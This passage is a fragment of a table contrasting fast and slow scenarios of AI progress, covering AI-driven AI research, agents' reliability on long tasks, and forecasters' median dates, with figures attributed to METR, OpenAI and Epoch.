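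| AI doing AI research | Each model speeds up the next | Much more AI work but only slightly faster progress | METR estimates that Anthropic's pace doubled, but most of the evidence is secret |
| Real work | Agents finish long jobs reliably | A wide gap remains between tests and jobs | Success on OpenAI's 4–8 hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent, and no model met Epoch's standard for employees |
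| Forecasters | Median dates move earlier | Median dates stay decades away | Medians of 2047 and 2050 for a demanding definition, before METR's report on Anthropic |
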